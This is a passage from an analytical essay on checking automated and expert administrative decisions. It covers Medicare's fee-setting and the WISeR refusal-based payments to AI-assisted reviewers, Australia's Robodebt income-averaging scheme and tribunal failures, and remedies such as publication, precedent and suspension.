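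One recent decision counts against the simplest version of the criticism. The American College of Cardiology's *CMS Releases 2026 Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025) reports that the committee recommended cutting the work value of a heart procedure, left atrial appendage closure, from 14.00 to 10.25, and that CMS agreed. The College and two other heart societies protested that the survey behind the new value was deeply flawed, and began another for the committee's January 2026 meeting. Specialists can evidently lose 27% of a procedure's work value. But they could still dominate as a group, because Medicare offsets changes in relative values by adjusting the common dollar amount, so a cut to one specialty slightly raises payments to the others.

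For 2026, CMS also bypassed the committee by cutting the work values of about 9,000 billing codes by 2.5%, including those for surgery and reading scans, according to Advisory Board (2025). CMS reasoned that doctors get faster at such services over time, and it doubted the committee's surveys because few doctors answer them and those who do may be biased. Office visits, care management and mental health services kept their values, and CMS expects the change to support primary care. Dozens of doctors' organisations objected, and further cuts are likely every three years, according to *Physicians criticize CMS’ efficiency adjustment* in Becker's Hospital Review.

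A uniform cut can correct a bias that all the values share, but when only some values are wrong, it also changes the accurate ones. Suppose two operations each have a work value of 10, but surgeons have become faster at one of them, which should now be 9. A 2.5% cut lowers both to 9.75. This reduces the first value's error from 1 to 0.75 but makes the other value 0.25 too low. Hospitals' records of how long each operation took would be better evidence than either a survey or a flat percentage. A planning committee that depends on experts with a stake in the outcome should collect measurements like these before it needs to disagree with those experts.

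### Paying reviewers from what they refuse

How reviewers are paid can also give them a financial stake in the outcome. In January 2026 Medicare began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) programme, in which contractors use AI to help screen certain services. It covers New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Doctors can ask for approval before treating a patient. If they don't, the contractor reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

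CMS pays the contractors only a share of the spending they avert, so they earn nothing for approving a request. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, when a contractor refuses a request made in advance, CMS takes the average regional spending on that service and applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the contractor's quality. If the average is $3,000 and the contractor ends up with 10% of it, the contractor earns $300 for a refusal that stands.

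CMS says several rules discourage wrongful refusals:

- A licensed clinician must confirm that the request doesn't meet Medicare's existing criteria.
- Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinical reviewer.
- The contractor gets at most one payment per patient for a service, and bears the cost of handling every resubmission.
- The contractor loses its payment if an appeal overturns the refusal.
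- CMS audits decisions, and can cut payments or end the contract if they are inaccurate or late.

The programme also excludes emergencies and services that would be dangerous to delay, according to Warren County, New Jersey. The National Law Review reports that a contractor earns nothing if it approves a resubmitted request within 120 days.

Most of the financial rules only take back a fee that the contractor shouldn't have earned. Suppose the contractor earned $300 for each of 100 wrongful refusals, and patients and doctors challenged about 12% of them, the rate at which they appeal against private Medicare insurers. Even if every challenge succeeded, the contractor would keep 88 fees, or $26,400. Unlimited resubmissions should raise the number of challenges, but the contractor would still keep the fee for any wrongful refusal that nobody challenged.

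Audits could be a stronger deterrent. If CMS audited 5% of refusals and nobody appealed, the penalty for each wrong refusal it found would have to exceed $5,700, or 19 times the fee, to make wrongful refusals unprofitable. Losing a contract could cost far more, so the deterrent depends on whether contractors believe CMS would end one.

In *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article in The Contrarian, Reuben Steiger criticises WISeR as a system that profits from refusals. He describes serious harm from earlier automated systems but gives no evidence of wrongful refusals under WISeR, which was only months old. His objection to the incentive is still sound. A planning committee could avoid the problem by paying reviewers the same for approvals and refusals, and judging them by how many seeded errors they catch, both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals.

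### Why Robodebt survived its tribunal

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income people had reported to the welfare department with tax records. Many recipients had to report their income every fortnight, but the software averaged their pay over a longer period. Suppose a student earned A$1,300 a fortnight for 10 fortnights, then studied without pay and received benefits for the other 16. Averaging the A$13,000 over the year gives A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150, the software would calculate an overpayment of A$175 in each of the 16 fortnights, or A$2,800 in total. A 10% "recovery fee" would bring the debt to A$3,080, although the student had reported everything correctly.

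Recipients then had to disprove the debt. Before the scheme, compliance officers reviewed the most suspicious cases by hand and could ask employers for pay records. The department's own lawyers advised in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law.

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. According to the Royal Commission's findings, summarised in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), tribunal members questioned the use of averaging in 431 first-tier decisions from 2016 to 2022 and accepted it in about 114. Together, that is roughly one decision for every 800 people the scheme pursued. A ruling against a debt helped the person who had appealed, but the software kept calculating everyone else's debts the same way.

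Secrecy was one reason the rulings didn't spread. First-tier hearings were private, usually with only the applicant present, and the tribunal didn't publish its decisions. It usually published second-tier decisions, but a case reached that tier only if someone appealed. Applicants who had won had no reason to appeal, and the department chose never to. Terry Carney, a tribunal member who repeatedly ruled against the debts, told the Royal Commission that the department had previously "rapidly appealed" in most cases where a major policy was at stake, according to The New Daily (2023).

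In March 2017 Carney asked the department to address specific legal questions and invited it to a hearing. The department did not attend and sent written submissions that left two of the questions unanswered. When he ruled averaging unlawful, the department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge his ruling. In May 2018 department staff were advised not to appeal another case because an appeal would put the method "squarely into the public arena".

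The rulings also set no precedent. The department didn't tell later tribunal members about Carney's decision, though Kyrou says its duties as a litigant required it to. The Canberra Times reports that the Royal Commission found the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in the rulings. The department's excuse was that some members had accepted averaging, so it used the 114 decisions in its favour to justify ignoring the other 431.

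The rulings also did not reach the people who could have changed the scheme. The Royal Commission found that the departments had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions or raising important ones with senior staff, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024). Nobody told the department's head about the adverse rulings. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the internal reviews, admitted she had never read the key 2017 decision, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

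Outside bodies didn't stop the scheme either. In 2015 the government had withdrawn funding from the Administrative Review Council, which could have looked for patterns across cases. In a preface quoted by APRA (2024), Australia's banking regulator, the Commissioner found that the Ombudsman, the information commissioner and the tribunal had presented no "hindrance to the Scheme's continuance". According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and the scheme ended in 2020. It ended more than three years after Carney's ruling.

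### Making one decision change the rest

Publishing decisions is the least burdensome remedy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-tier decisions with important conclusions about law or policy. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, must now publish such decisions. Other recipients could have cited Carney's ruling from March 2017 if they had known about it. Publication needn't delay the applicant's case or block any other decision. It mainly takes staff time to remove private details and find the important decisions among thousands.

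An agency can still ignore a published ruling. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating another group of debts. Eight weeks later the department announced it would follow its own interpretation of the law. The Ombudsman called the issue complex, and the department may be right. But until a court settles the question, people with these debts can't be sure what they owe.

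Precedent would make a ruling harder to ignore. The new tribunal has a Guidance and Appeals Panel of two or three members, including its president or a deputy. Other members must take the panel's guidance into account in similar cases, and the agency must take part in the panel's hearings. Kyrou, a judge and then the old tribunal's president, was confident that this and the other reforms would stop another Robodebt, but he acknowledged that an agency could still avoid a ruling by settling the case in the applicant's favour. He answered that the president could also alert ministers and refer the issue to the revived Administrative Review Council.

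A precedent also spreads mistakes. About one in five of the Robodebt decisions accepted averaging. If a typical early decision had bound every later member, the chance of binding them to that mistake would have been roughly 20%. Waiting for a senior panel reduces this risk, but members must then either delay similar cases or decide them without guidance.

A duty to fix the model would go further by giving the operator a fixed period after a ruling that a method was unlawful to change it for everyone or appeal to a court. In the Robodebt litigation, the Federal Court said that the government could have avoided the hardship by doing either. However, a wrong ruling would block correct decisions until a higher court reversed it. The operator would also have to find and recalculate past cases, which is slow if it hasn't kept the data.

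An auditor can look for signs that the operator has missed such a ruling. The tribunal changed 26% of the social security payment decisions it received in 2022–23 and 49% the next year, according to the Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper*. A note to the figures mentions decisions about another income method that had been found unlawful. After a jump like this, someone should check whether the cases share a cause.

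The Australian Government says it accepted all the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. They include opening algorithms to independent experts and considering a body to audit automated decisions. But in March 2026 the member of parliament Kate Chaney (2026) was still calling for a law to govern how the public service uses automation. The Attorney-General's Department's *Social Security Inquiry* gives a deadline of 30 June 2026 for the revived council's social security report, which the council was still finalising when it approved its 2025–26 annual report.

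Suspension gives the fastest protection but can be the most expensive. The Royal Commission recommended that the department generally stop recovering a debt while someone disputes it. That would have protected people who appealed, but protecting everyone else would have required suspending the whole method. Either measure would have delayed collecting some valid debts. In 2023–24 the typical first review took 15 weeks and the typical second review took 21, so going through both might have delayed collection by about 36 weeks.

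A delay of 36 weeks does much more harm when a planning system is allocating labour and steel. Suppose the council suspends decisions on ten disputed clinics, each needing 3 units of labour and 2 of steel, and keeps those resources idle until the appeals finish. At the shadow prices, the idle labour and steel are worth 80 of the plan's 280 points for the year. Over 36 weeks, the city would lose about 55 points, or a fifth of the plan's value, if it couldn't make up the lost time.

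The committee could suspend a debt immediately, because the government can collect the money later if the debt turns out to be valid. Before suspending a valuation that allocates hospital beds, it would need a temporary replacement, such as the last valuation that passed an audit, so that patients still get care during the appeal.
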